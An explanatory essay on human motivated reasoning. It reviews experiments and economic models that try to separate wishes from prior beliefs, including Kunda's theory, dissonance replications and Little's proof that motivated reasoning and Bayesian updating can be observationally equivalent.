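# Motivated reasoning: how wishes and self-image shape judgement, and how far the effect can be measured

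## What motivated reasoning is and how it differs from other errors

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a wish to reach a particular conclusion changes how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. For example, a smoker may keep finding faults with a study of lung cancer, or a sports fan may blame a defeat on one lucky bounce. The conclusion often flatters the person who reaches it or keeps them in good standing with a group. Psychologists did most of the early experiments, and economists, political scientists, lawyers and philosophers have since taken up the subject. Most people can recall an example of motivated reasoning, but demonstrating it is harder because people tend to have reasons as well as wishes for believing what they do.

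Peter Ditto and David Lopez tried to demonstrate motivated reasoning in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They told people that a saliva test would show whether they had an enzyme deficiency. Each person wet a strip of paper and decided when the test had finished. Some had heard that the strip would turn green if they were healthy, others that it would turn green if they had the deficiency. The strip was plain paper and never changed colour, so only its meaning differed between the groups. According to a retelling by the psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, the people hoping for green waited longer. Across this experiment and a further one, people with the unwelcome result were also more likely to repeat the test, rated it as less accurate, and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have spoiled it.

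Ditto and Lopez concluded that people examine unwelcome evidence more closely and so need more of it before they accept it. But the unwelcome result was probably also the more surprising one. The social psychologist Ziva Kunda had already raised this objection in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), about two earlier experiments by Ditto and others that used a fictitious deficiency. College students tend to assume they are healthier than average. A student who believes this has reason to doubt a test that finds something wrong, whatever the student would like to be true.

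### What a person with no wish would do

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which new evidence should move a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is how probable a person thinks a claim is before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is how probable they think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayesian updating uses the likelihood ratio to get from the prior to the posterior.

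Suppose a woman thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of having the deficiency, which is odds of 1 to 9. The strip gives a bad result for 80 per cent of people who have the deficiency and 20 per cent of people who do not, so the likelihood ratio of a bad result is 80/20, or 4. After a bad result, her posterior odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent. Although the test is fairly good, she is right to keep thinking that she is probably healthy.

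Suppose that she is unsure whether the strip works. She thinks it equally likely to be sound, as above, or useless, giving everybody a bad result half the time. If the strip is sound, she should expect a bad result with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26; if it is useless, 0.5. A bad result therefore lowers her confidence that the strip is sound from 50 to about 34 per cent, and a good result raises it to about 60. So a person with no preference about the result would also trust the test less after bad news, as the participants did. If she had started with even odds of having the deficiency, neither result would have changed her confidence in the strip.

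The experiments that answer the objection try to hold people's prior beliefs fixed while varying what they want to be true. In a 1987 study, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men, who presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to lose, showed no such gap. Men are a good but imperfect control, because a woman who has drunk coffee for years and feels well has some evidence about the risk to women that a man lacks.

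Random assignment is a better way to separate motivated reasoning from differences in prior beliefs. Klein and Kunda (1989) told people that they would play a history trivia game and showed them a man getting a perfect score on sample questions. They randomly assigned people to expect him as their partner or their opponent. Those who expected him as a partner rated him as better at history than those who expected him as an opponent. Since the assignment carried no information about the man, a difference in priors seems unlikely to explain the result.

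Ditto returned to the problem of separating beliefs from wishes in 2024, in work with Celniker. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), describes the work. Participants stated whether they thought a policy was effective and, separately, whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some without knowing its results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues caution that people may believe a policy works because they want it to, or want it because they believe it works, and that measuring the two separately does not remove this influence.

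### Kunda's theory

Kunda defined motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a piece of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals, the wish to reach the correct conclusion whatever it is, from directional goals, the wish to reach one particular conclusion. In her account, people with accuracy goals use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate, while people with directional goals use those most likely to yield the conclusion they want.

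Accuracy goals often improve judgement. In a simulated murder trial run by Philip Tetlock in 1983, people who expected to justify their verdicts to others relied less on whichever evidence came first. This happened only when they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdicts, which suggests that the expectation changed how they took the evidence in. But accuracy goals can also make judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found that people who expected to justify their predictions were swayed more by irrelevant information than others were, apparently because they thought harder about all the information they had.

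The most distinctive part of the theory is the limit it places on directional goals. People try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can build it. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result. The case looks sound to the person who made it, who does not notice that a different wish would have brought different memories and rules to mind. For example, even the trivia players who expected to face the man as an opponent rated him above average, because they had seen his perfect score. But they played down his score by giving luck a larger role in the game and by supposing that the average student was good at it too.

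One study that found no bias is also evidence for the limit. In several experiments, people liked a stranger more once they expected to date or meet them. Omoto and Borgida (1988) found no such effect among white men who expected to date a white woman, but the men knew little about her except her preferences in things like food and colours. Kunda suggests they had too little information to justify liking her. She acknowledged that the evidence for her proposed mechanism, a biased search through memory, was mostly indirect. The limits could also reflect a compromise between wanting to adopt a new attitude and wanting to keep the old one.

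The effect of having both kinds of goal is less clear. Kunda suspected that wanting to be accurate might make a directional bias worse, since the extra effort could go into a better justification. She noted that nobody had seriously tested this. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, later experimenters have reduced the bias somewhat by paying people for accuracy or prompting them to think about accuracy. Researchers still disagree about whether people who reason well are less prone to the bias or merely better at defending what they already think.

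The theory was also meant to settle an old dispute. Early social psychologists assumed that people believe things because they want to. In the 1970s critics, among them Miller and Ross (1975), replied that every supposed demonstration could be explained without motivation, because people's prior beliefs could make flattering conclusions plausible. Some theorists decided that no experiment could distinguish the two accounts, since both predicted the same data, a problem later called observational equivalence. Kunda's strongest reply came from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when, for instance, they have argued for something they do not believe. They tend to shift their attitude towards what they said, but not if they have taken a tranquilliser, and less if they blame their unease on something else, such as a pill. A theory that leaves out feelings has trouble explaining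 these results. The critics had also appealed to simplicity, but Kunda argued that a motivational account was simpler, because one process covered many findings that would otherwise each need a special assumption about priors. This is a fair argument about the literature as a whole, but it cannot show whether motivation explains the result of any single experiment that lacks a control for priors.

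### Confirmation bias, plain error, lying and wishing

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, whether or not one wishes it to be true. Edwards and Smith (1996) described it as "widely accepted" that prior beliefs affect how closely people scrutinise evidence. Snyder and Cantor (1979) had people with no stake in the answer read an account of a woman's behaviour and, days later, judge whether she suited a particular job. Those asked about a job for an extravert recalled more of her outgoing behaviour, and those asked about a job for an introvert recalled more of her reserved behaviour.

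Pessimism is hard to classify. A man convinced that he is ill reads every ache as a symptom and dismisses every negative test. He favours evidence for a belief that he dreads, so this looks like confirmation bias working against his wishes. Yet he may also want to have been right, or to be spared a disappointment. Kunda allowed for something like this when she suggested that giving up any long-held belief may be unpleasant in itself. But if every reluctance to change one's mind counts as a wish, motivated reasoning can no longer be distinguished from confirmation bias. It therefore seems better to speak of motivated reasoning only where there is some evidence of the wish apart from the belief.

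Motivated reasoning and confirmation bias may also share a mechanism. Kunda thought it possible that a wish only determines which question a person asks ("Is my date nice?"), and that the ordinary habit of looking for confirming instances then produces the biased answer. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, explain both biases, along with several others, with a single model in which a network of connected beliefs settles into a coherent state and produces errors when some elements carry too much weight.

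Ordinary errors do not depend on what a person wants to be true. People commonly ignore base rates (how common something is to begin with) even when they have no stake in the answer. A wish does not always add to the error. Ginossar and Trope (1987) gave people a well-known puzzle in which a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and green cars may be rare. Most people overlook the rarity. People told to answer as the green car company's lawyer took it into account and gave much lower estimates of the chance that the car was green when green cars were rare, as Bayes' rule requires. The wish led them to the better method, although Kunda noted that they may simply have thought harder in general, which the design could not exclude. Motivated reasoning is therefore a matter of how someone arrives at a belief, and the belief may well be true.

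Lying differs from motivated reasoning because the liar knows what he is doing. In an explanation republished in the journalist Chris Mooney's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan stresses that people who reason this way do not consciously decide to believe something because it suits them. But a lie can turn into a belief. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) induced people to describe a dull task as very enjoyable. Those people later rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while people who had told no such story rated it −0.45. They had come to believe what they said, but only a little. Self-deception, in which a person comes to hold a false belief because they want it to be true, is related but more puzzling.

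Wishing for something does not by itself change what a person believes. Someone can buy a lottery ticket and hope to win while knowing the odds exactly. Experiments do not always separate hope from belief, however. Marks (1951) asked children whether they would draw a picture card from a pack whose proportion of pictures they knew. More of them predicted a picture when it won a point than when it lost one. They may have thought a picture more likely, or they may only have been guessing hopefully. Arrowood and Ross (1966) found that people who had put different amounts of effort into preparing for a test differed in how likely they said they were to take it, but gave similar percentages for people in their position generally. The wish may have changed what they meant by "likely" without changing the percentage they would estimate.

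### Where in the process a wish can act

A wish can act at several points between meeting a piece of evidence and recalling it a year later. The saliva strip can illustrate each of them:

- Perceiving: seeing a faint tinge of green on blank paper.
- Searching: testing again after a bad result but not after a good one, or reading only articles about false alarms.
- Evaluating: deciding that the test is unreliable because the result is unwelcome.
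- Updating: accepting that a bad result is four times as likely for people with the deficiency, but moving as if it were only twice as likely, from 10 to 18 per cent where Bayes' rule requires 31.
- Remembering: forgetting the bad result, or recalling it as inconclusive.

The evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. Hutmacher and colleagues consider evaluation the clearest and most studied. For memory, a 1999 meta-analysis found only a small advantage for welcome information, with wide variation between studies. People may seek out or remember unwelcome evidence in order to argue against it, so attention to either welcome or unwelcome evidence can pass for motivated reasoning. Some researchers hold that wishes do not affect updating at all, and that any distortion enters earlier, when people choose and judge the evidence.

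Even at the evaluating stage, researchers disagree about what the wish changes. Ditto argues that it changes how much people think, since they accept good news quickly and look hard at bad news. Kunda argues that it changes which rules and comparisons they use. Both could be true, but the people waiting over a blank strip fit Ditto's account better.

Researchers also disagree about which wishes count. Kunda's definition includes any preference about the outcome, even a wish to save effort. Carpenter (2019) argues that such wishes bias reasoning only to the extent that they affect a person's self-image. On this view, a coffee drinker resists news that coffee is harmful more because being a coffee drinker is part of who they are than because they would lose a pleasure. Hutmacher and colleagues think it reasonable to treat relevance to the self as the main predictor of how strong the bias will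 be, but they leave open whether it is always involved. Against Carpenter they cite Palminteri and others (2017), who found a similar bias in abstract learning tasks that had no bearing on anyone's identity, though nobody yet knows whether the same mechanism causes it.

The saliva test is an awkward case for Carpenter too. An enzyme deficiency threatens a person's health but does not obviously threaten their self-image. One could reply that most people think of themselves as healthy, but if self-image can be extended to cover every wish, it predicts nothing. Kahan makes a related point about motivated reasoning in general, that an explanation risks being circular if it names a motive but not the mechanism by which the motive shapes the belief.

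## Why people would come to believe what they wish: comfort, confidence and persuasion

False beliefs can harm the people who hold them. A man who talks himself out of a diagnosis, for example, goes without treatment. Anyone who claims that wishes shape beliefs therefore has to explain what benefit could outweigh this harm. Psychologists and economists have suggested that a wished-for belief may protect people's self-image, feel pleasant, keep them working, or help them convince others.

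### Protecting the self-image

One explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957). People who have argued against their own view feel discomfort, and since they cannot take the argument back, the easiest way to end the discomfort is to change the view. Later psychologists gave free choice a central part in the theory. A student who opposes higher tuition fees but was ordered to write in favour of them can blame the experimenter, while one who agreed freely can blame only herself and so would be expected to change her attitude more.

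Croyle and Cooper (1983) found such an effect with 30 students, ten in each of three groups, who wrote about banning alcohol on campus. The difference was 2.4 standard deviations, compared with a typical 0.4 in social psychology. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) based a much larger experiment on this one, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, and reported it in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Most laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the topic. The experimenters told one group to write in favour, asked another to do so but reminded them that they were free to refuse, and had a third write about something else.

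The reminder did make people feel freer (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale), but it did not change their attitudes. Support for the policy averaged 2.60 among those who wrote in favour by choice and 2.66 among those who wrote under instruction. It was 2.14 in the third group, so writing the essay had a modest effect, of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Dissonance could explain that, but so could simple persuasion, since anyone who spends a few minutes thinking up arguments for higher fees has met some arguments for higher fees. The essay writers did feel more conflicted than the third group. But among those who wrote by choice, the people who felt most conflicted ended up supporting the policy less, which is hard to square with discomfort driving the change. (Perhaps the fiercest opponents of the policy both suffered most and moved least.)

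Critics replied that people in the instructed group still felt fairly free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies had reported even more freedom in their instructed groups and still claimed support for the theory. They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments, most with 25 people or fewer in each group. This weakens Kunda's best argument against the sceptics, which rested on experiments of the same kind. Zanna and Cooper (1974), who let people attribute their unease to a pill, had groups that averaged ten members. None of the 39 laboratories gave people a pill, so that finding may still hold up, but it needs a larger test.

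Claude Steele's theory of self-affirmation (1988) replaces the need for consistency with a need for self-worth. On this theory, people protect a general sense of being decent and capable, so they can make up for a threat in one part of life by thinking well of themselves in another. In the usual experiment, people write about a value that matters to them, such as family, and then read something unwelcome. Writing about family gives them no evidence about coffee or the climate, so if it makes them readier to accept unwelcome facts on those subjects, their prior beliefs can hardly explain the change.

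The effect of self-affirmation depends on the subject. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change*, a meta-analysis, found that affirmed people accepted health messages more readily, and that their intentions to change improved by 0.14 standard deviations and their behaviour by 0.32. In politics there seems to be no effect. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, Lyons, Farhart and colleagues (2021) pooled studies by separate research teams, including unpublished ones, on outcomes such as conspiracy beliefs and dislike of the other party. They looked for an effect among the people the theory singles out, such as strong partisans, and the pooled estimate was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.004. Results in schools have also been disappointing, though the outcome there was achievement rather than bias. In *New Evidence on Self-Affirmation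 Effects and Theorized Sources of Heterogeneity*, Hanselman, Rozek and colleagues (2017) repeated the procedures of a large trial that had found benefits, in the same setting, and could rule out any benefit above 0.10.

One could defend Steele by saying that partisans care about their standing with their party, which a private essay about family does nothing to secure. That may be right, but it would mean they are protecting that standing, not their self-image.

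### Pleasure from the belief itself

Belief-based utility is the satisfaction or distress that comes from holding a belief, apart from any use the belief has in action. Looking forward to a holiday is pleasant even if it later rains. In Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), *Optimal Expectations*, two economists build a theory of optimism on this. Their simplest case has two periods. In the first, a person chooses what to do and looks forward to the result; in the second, the result arrives. If the two periods count equally, and setting aside any discount for delay, well-being is

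W = ½ Ê[u] + ½ E[u]

where E[u] is the satisfaction that the person's choice will bring on average, given the true odds, and Ê[u] is the satisfaction that they expect. The best belief is the one that makes W largest. Raising Ê is good in itself, but the person also acts on the belief, and a bad enough choice lowers E.

Suppose a woman is organising an outdoor concert, and the true chance of a dry day is 50 per cent. If she hires a tent, the concert is worth 8 to her on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Without a tent it is worth 10 on a dry day and −20 on a wet one.

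| Chance of a dry day, as she sees it | Her choice | What she looks forward to | What she gets on average | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | tent | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 70% | tent | 5.6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 90% | tent | 7.2 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 95% | no tent | 8.5 | −5 | 1.75 |
| 100% | no tent | 10.0 | −5 | 2.5 |

Up to about 91 per cent, her optimism does no harm, because she hires the tent anyway. Beyond that point she takes a gamble that she would refuse if she knew the odds. Most choices are matters of degree, such as how many chairs to rent, and there the harm grows gradually. Because a slight departure from the best choice does almost no harm, while the pleasure of anticipation grows in proportion to the optimism, Brunnermeier and Parker conclude that a little optimism is usually worth having. Their theory can also explain why some investors expect too much from their portfolios and favour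 assets with a small chance of a very large gain.

The formula leaves out disappointment. If the organiser suffers on a wet day in proportion to her hopes, much of the gain disappears. More seriously, the theory predicts optimism, but the evidence for it is mixed. Rigoli (2026) reports in *Bayes or Pascal?* that reviews of how desirability affects judgements of probability have found optimism in some studies, pessimism in others and neither in the rest.

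The theory is also hard to test. The people in Brunnermeier and Parker's model adopt their beliefs once and then update them by Bayes' rule, which can be read as choosing a prior. To an outsider watching them respond to evidence, they would look like good Bayesians who happened to start out optimistic.

### Confidence as a remedy for weak will

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2002) gave confidence a practical use. They assumed that people give too much weight to the present, so that they plan to do worthwhile things and then put them off. Confidence can get them started. Their argument runs as follows, with invented numbers:

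1. A student gets news about her ability. Half the time it is neutral, and her chance of finishing a thesis is 90 per cent if she tries. Half the time it is bad, and her chance is 50 per cent.
2. Later she may or may not remember bad news.
3. She then decides whether to start. The work costs her 4 in effort now, and a finished thesis is worth 10 later. But at that moment she counts later benefits at half their value, so she starts only if she puts her chance at 80 per cent or more (half of 10, times 0.8, is 4).

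When she first hears the news, effort and reward lie in the future, so she would want to start if her chance of success were above 40 per cent. After bad news, she therefore wants her later self to start but knows it will refuse. If she forgets the news and believes her chance is 90 per cent, she starts.

But she probably knows that she tends to forget bad news. If she forgot all of it, then remembering none would tell her nothing. She would put her chance at 70 per cent and never start, even when the news had been neutral. Forgetting can lead her to start only if she forgets bad news no more than a third of the time. Suppose three of six such students get neutral news and three get bad news, which one of them forgets. Four students then remember no bad news. Three of them have a 90 per cent chance and one has 50, so their average is 80, which is just enough for them to start. So a person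 can fool herself to some extent even if she reasons correctly about her own forgetfulness.

A strength of this account is that it explains how a false belief can bring someone real benefits as well as a better mood. It also predicts that people who face hard work for a distant reward should have such beliefs. But confidence can also make people lazy. A student who thinks herself brilliant may decide that she need not study, and Bénabou and Tirole accepted that in such cases people might do better to play down their ability. Forgetting is also dangerous when the news is very bad, because it can lead people to take on work that isn't worth the effort. If the student's real chance is 20 per cent, the thesis is worth 2 to her on average but takes effort equivalent to 4. The account also requires people to forget or discount bad news about themselves, and memory experiments give only modest support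 for this.

In *Mindful Economics* (2016), Bénabou and Tirole add moral self-esteem, relief from anxiety, social identity and religious faith to the list of needs that beliefs can serve. The longer list covers many more cases, but it also makes it easier to find a need that fits any belief after the fact.

### Persuading other people

William von Hippel, a psychologist, and Robert Trivers, an evolutionary biologist, argued in 2011 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Someone who believes his own story doesn't have to hide the truth, an effort that can give a liar away. If others discover that the story is false, they are also likely to punish him less than they would a liar. Rigoli cites several studies in which people who showed more confidence were more persuasive, and people who have to argue a case often come to believe it.

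The argument assumes that lying is risky because others can detect it. But Bond and DePaulo (2006), pooling about two hundred studies, found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths only 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Von Hippel and Trivers thought such studies understate the risk of getting caught, because the liars in them have little to lose and nobody questions them.

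An online essay, *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, raises a different objection. Its author describes playing a computer game at ten at night and finding reasons not to go to bed yet, with nobody else there to persuade. The author also points out that people often insist they did nothing wrong when admitting fault and apologising would plainly serve them better. A defender could say that a habit which evolved for arguing with others also operates when a person is alone, much as people gesture on the telephone. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. The essay suggests instead that motivated reasoning has no use at all. On this account, humans have an old tendency to seek whatever feels good soon and a newer ability to plan far ahead, and excuses let the old tendency override the newer ability. This explains the late-night game better than it explains why gamblers overrate their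 lottery tickets, as one commenter noted, unless the hope is itself the reward, which is Brunnermeier and Parker's view.

### Belief as an unconscious decision

Rigoli's model allows for all of these motives. Pascal argued that one should decide whether to believe in God by weighing the probability that God exists against what one stands to gain or lose. Rigoli proposes that people already form their ordinary beliefs like this, without noticing. First they estimate probabilities by Bayes' rule. Then they work out how much each belief would be worth to them:

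value of believing A = Σ V(A, H) × P(H | evidence)

Here V(A, H) is what a person expects to gain from believing A if H is true, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses H. The belief with the highest value becomes the conscious belief, and the person's confidence is the difference between that value and the next highest.

In Rigoli's example, someone unconsciously estimates a 20 per cent chance that the climate is changing dramatically. Believing in the change is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it is not, so the expected value of that belief is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. Believing that it is a hoax is worth 2. The person therefore believes in climate change despite the low estimate, with a confidence of 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. Someone who dreads being caught unprepared might have values like these.

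In this model, judgement depends on the benefit of believing a hypothesis, and wanting it to be true makes no difference. A woman who wants to be healthy gains the same from being healthy whatever she believes, so that wish doesn't affect her judgement. But missing a real cancer would harm her far more than a false alarm, so she will tend to overestimate the danger. Rigoli cites an experiment by Harris and others (2009) in which people judged how likely a child was to pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. They gave higher estimates if the child's father could put up a fence after hearing their judgement than if he could do nothing. This fits the model, but people who want the fence built have a reason to *say* that the danger is high, whatever they believe.

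Two features of the model look wrong. First, confidence rises with the stakes even when the evidence stays the same. If every value in the climate example were ten times as large, confidence would rise from 1.6 to 16. Rigoli caps values, so that even a billion dollars could not make someone believe an absurdity, but the problem remains below the cap. Second, Rigoli describes confirmation bias as a stronger response to evidence that fits one's beliefs, but models it as a fixed bonus for keeping the belief one already holds. This bonus makes the belief harder to give up, but it does not make the response to evidence uneven. Suppose a correct belief is worth 5 and a mistaken one 2 to each of two people, and only one of them gets a bonus of 1 for continuing to believe in climate change. If evidence raises the probability from 50 to 70 per cent, the lead of that belief over its rival grows by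 1.2 for both people. If evidence lowers the probability to 30 per cent, the lead falls by 1.2 for both.

Rigoli concedes that the model is flexible enough to be criticised as a just-so story. If the values can be chosen freely, it can fit almost any belief. It can be tested only when an experimenter sets the values.

### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts differ most over beliefs that lead to no action. For Brunnermeier and Parker, these are the least harmful to distort. If the organiser had no tent to hire, she would do best to feel certain of sunshine. In Bénabou and Tirole's 2002 account, there is no reason to distort them, because confidence is useful only if it gets a person to act. Von Hippel and Trivers should expect distortion mainly where there is somebody to convince. The orchard experiment shows how hard it can be to use these differences to tell the accounts apart. Its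 result might mean that people exaggerate a danger they can prevent, as Rigoli thinks, or that they play down a danger they can do nothing about, as Brunnermeier and Parker would expect.

Most of the accounts imply, for different reasons, that higher stakes for accuracy should reduce the bias. Bénabou's lecture *Beliefs and Misbeliefs* (2021) treats this as a mark of motivated beliefs in general, which resist evidence but respond to incentives, unlike a fixed habit such as ignoring base rates. In the thesis example, if the reward doubled to 20, the student would start even if she remembered the bad news, so she would have no need to forget it. In Rigoli's climate example, suppose the hoax belief is worth 2 whether or not it is correct, and either belief earns a bonus if it is correct. Once the bonus passes about 2.7, the person switches to the more probable belief. If *Why Motivated Reasoning?*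 is right, a reward that arrives next month should reduce the bias much less than an immediate one. Kunda, however, suspected that a wish to be accurate could make the bias worse.

The most direct evidence comes from two studies, cited in Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), that paid Americans for correct answers to factual questions about politics. The payments narrowed the gap between the answers of the two parties' supporters, but did not make the answers much more accurate. Little's explanation is that both groups know equally little about these facts and differ only in what they would like to be true, so when money makes them set the wish aside, they make similar guesses. They may also have been cheering for their side without believing what they said, in which case the payments changed only their answers.

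The accounts also differ over what happens when the contrary evidence is strong. In Little's model a person weighs how plausible a conclusion is against how welcome it is. For the simplest case, in which the person's uncertainty follows a bell curve, this gives

distortion = strength of the wish × variance of the belief

Evidence that cuts the variance to a quarter therefore cuts the distortion to a quarter, if the wish stays equally strong. Festinger expected that evidence against a belief could instead strengthen it in committed believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), he, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. The three reported that when neither came, the group believed more firmly and began to seek converts.

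Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used newly unsealed archives to dispute nearly all of this. The group had been seeking converts well before the date, Martin recanted, and the members soon gave up the prophecy and dispersed. Kelly also accuses the three psychologists of knowing that their account was false and of interfering with the group. Earlier, Hardyck and Braden (1962) had not found the reaction that the psychologists had reported in a group of Pentecostals whose predicted apocalypse did not happen, and Balch and others (1983) had found that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less convinced.

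## Why wishes and prior beliefs are hard to tell apart, and which experiments can do it

Festinger and his colleagues could observe believers meeting unwelcome evidence, but they could not control the evidence. The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper controlled it in a 1979 experiment on capital punishment with 48 students. Half supported the death penalty and thought that it deterred murder, and half opposed it and thought that it did not. Every student read about two studies that the psychologists had made up, one suggesting that executions reduced murder and one suggesting that they did not. One study compared murder rates before and after states changed their laws, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. For half of the students the before-and-after study favoured deterrence, and for the rest the comparison of neighbouring states did.

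Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing. The experimenters swapped the results while keeping the methods the same, so the quality of the methods cannot explain this. On average, both sides also said the reading had strengthened the view they already held. The experiment did not separate wishes from beliefs, because a student who wants executions to deter murder usually also believes that they do. Psychologists still often treat it as a demonstration of motivated reasoning, and *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, for example, calls it a classic.

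### A strong belief without a wish

A person with no preference can have reason to distrust a surprising study of capital punishment, just as with a surprising result from the saliva strip. Suppose a student is 95 per cent sure that executions deter murder, but would be just as happy to learn that they don't. She thinks any study is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that a sound study is right nine times in ten and an unsound one half the time. By Bayes' rule, she should then give a study that finds no deterrence a 22 per cent chance of being sound, and a study that finds deterrence a 63 per cent chance. A student who is 95 per cent sure of the opposite would reach the same figures with the findings swapped. Although neither cares about the answer, the two will disagree about which study was better, as the real students did.

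In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler found that scientists rated research more highly when it agreed with their beliefs, and he argued that Bayes' rule might justify this.

The students' growing certainty is harder to justify. The student in the example should treat the two studies as equal and opposite, and finish where she began, at 95 per cent. Lord, Ross and Lepper similarly thought it reasonable to doubt a surprising result, but not to become more certain after seeing balanced evidence. However, they relied on the students' own reports of how far their views had shifted, and people may not be good at judging that.

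### The argument that responses cannot settle it

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, a review that *Nature Climate Change* published the following year, apply Koehler's point to a whole field. They call it the observational equivalence problem. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. To show that a person reasoned towards a wish, a researcher must show that the person had the wish and that it changed how they handled the evidence.
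2. The researcher sees only a response, such as a rating of the evidence or a belief held afterwards.
3. The response of someone who wants only the truth depends on how sure they were beforehand and how much they trust the evidence. Bayes' rule does not dictate either.
4. People who want different conclusions usually also start from different beliefs and trust different sources.
5. Some combination of prior belief and trust, with no wish at all, will therefore produce almost any response that the researcher sees.
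6. So the response alone cannot show that a wish was at work.

Bayes' rule describes how to update a belief given a likelihood ratio, but it doesn't supply the ratio, which depends partly on how much a person trusts the source. In one experiment that Druckman and McGrath discuss, Americans read that scientists agree about the human causes of climate change. Democrats moved towards the scientists' view, as did Republicans who knew little about politics, but well-informed Republicans did not. They may have been protecting a belief, or they may have had little trust in climate scientists to begin with. A researcher who finds scientists obviously trustworthy is likely to mistake this lack of trust for an effort to protect a belief.

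Prior beliefs might explain even the results of a few experiments in which people who read an argument moved away from its conclusion. For instance, three of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change reduced support for it among Republicans. Someone who overhears a knowledgeable speaker advising an opponent has reason to do the opposite, and Republicans may have taken the messages as addressed to Democrats. I find this explanation a stretch for the messages that came from a Republican former congressman, but it is not impossible.

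A false belief is no more evidence of a wish than a stubborn one is. When people watched a film promoting a climate conspiracy theory, both liberals and conservatives became less likely to think that scientists agree about climate change. Both groups were responding to the bad evidence they had been shown.

Researchers can try to separate wishes from prior beliefs by measuring those beliefs and comparing people who share them. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that most experiments on political bias had not done this. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) summarise the complaint in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* Information that is far from a person's politics is usually also far from what the person already believes, and it can be rational to discount it for that reason. *Reasoning about climate change* concludes that an effect of party is not positive evidence of a political motive if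 it disappears once researchers account for prior beliefs.

But an effect that disappears when prior beliefs are controlled for is not evidence against a motive either. As Hutmacher and colleagues warned, a wish may have produced the prior belief, and then controlling for the belief also removes the effect of the wish.

Whether wishes or prior beliefs shape a judgement matters a good deal to anyone trying to change minds. Druckman and McGrath point out that people who want the truth will respond to evidence from a source they trust, which may be a religious leader rather than a scientist. Better evidence may do little to persuade people who want a particular conclusion until something changes what they want.

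### Little's result in numbers

The political scientist Andrew Little put the argument in mathematical form in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* and returned to the problem in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (Little 2025). He considered people who care about being right but also favour one conclusion. He showed that each has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with no such preference who would hold exactly the same beliefs after seeing any evidence.

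The reason is easy to see with odds. Suppose that a wish multiplies the odds in favour of the welcome claim:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × wish

Odds can be multiplied in any order, so a wish that multiplies them could just as well be part of the prior. Suppose a woman's evidence so far justifies even odds, and her wish doubles them. She then sees unwelcome evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Her odds become 1 × 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, or a probability of 40 per cent. A Bayesian who began with odds of 2 to 1 also ends up at 2/3. Both then see welcome evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.

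| Person | Belief at the start | After the unwelcome evidence | After the welcome evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, no wish | 50% | 25% | 57% |
| Even odds, and a wish that doubles them | 67% | 40% | 73% |
| Bayesian with odds of 2 to 1 | 67% | 40% | 73% |

Asking the wishful woman for her belief at the start would not reveal the influence of her wish. The wish has already raised her belief to 67 per cent, and from then on she updates just as the Bayesian does. Someone with no wish who starts at even odds ends up with a different belief, but a researcher who meets only the wishful woman cannot know that she should have started at 50 per cent.

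Little also concludes that if every wishful person has a Bayesian double, showing that people's responses could be Bayesian does not show that they have no wishes. Sceptics about motivated reasoning tend to overlook this.

The result depends on the assumption that the wish multiplies the odds once, by the same factor, whatever the evidence is and however many pieces arrive. This is reasonable if the wish applies to the conclusion, but a wish might instead change how a person interprets each piece of evidence. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) models motivated reasoning this way, with a preference that alters how informative people take a message to be.

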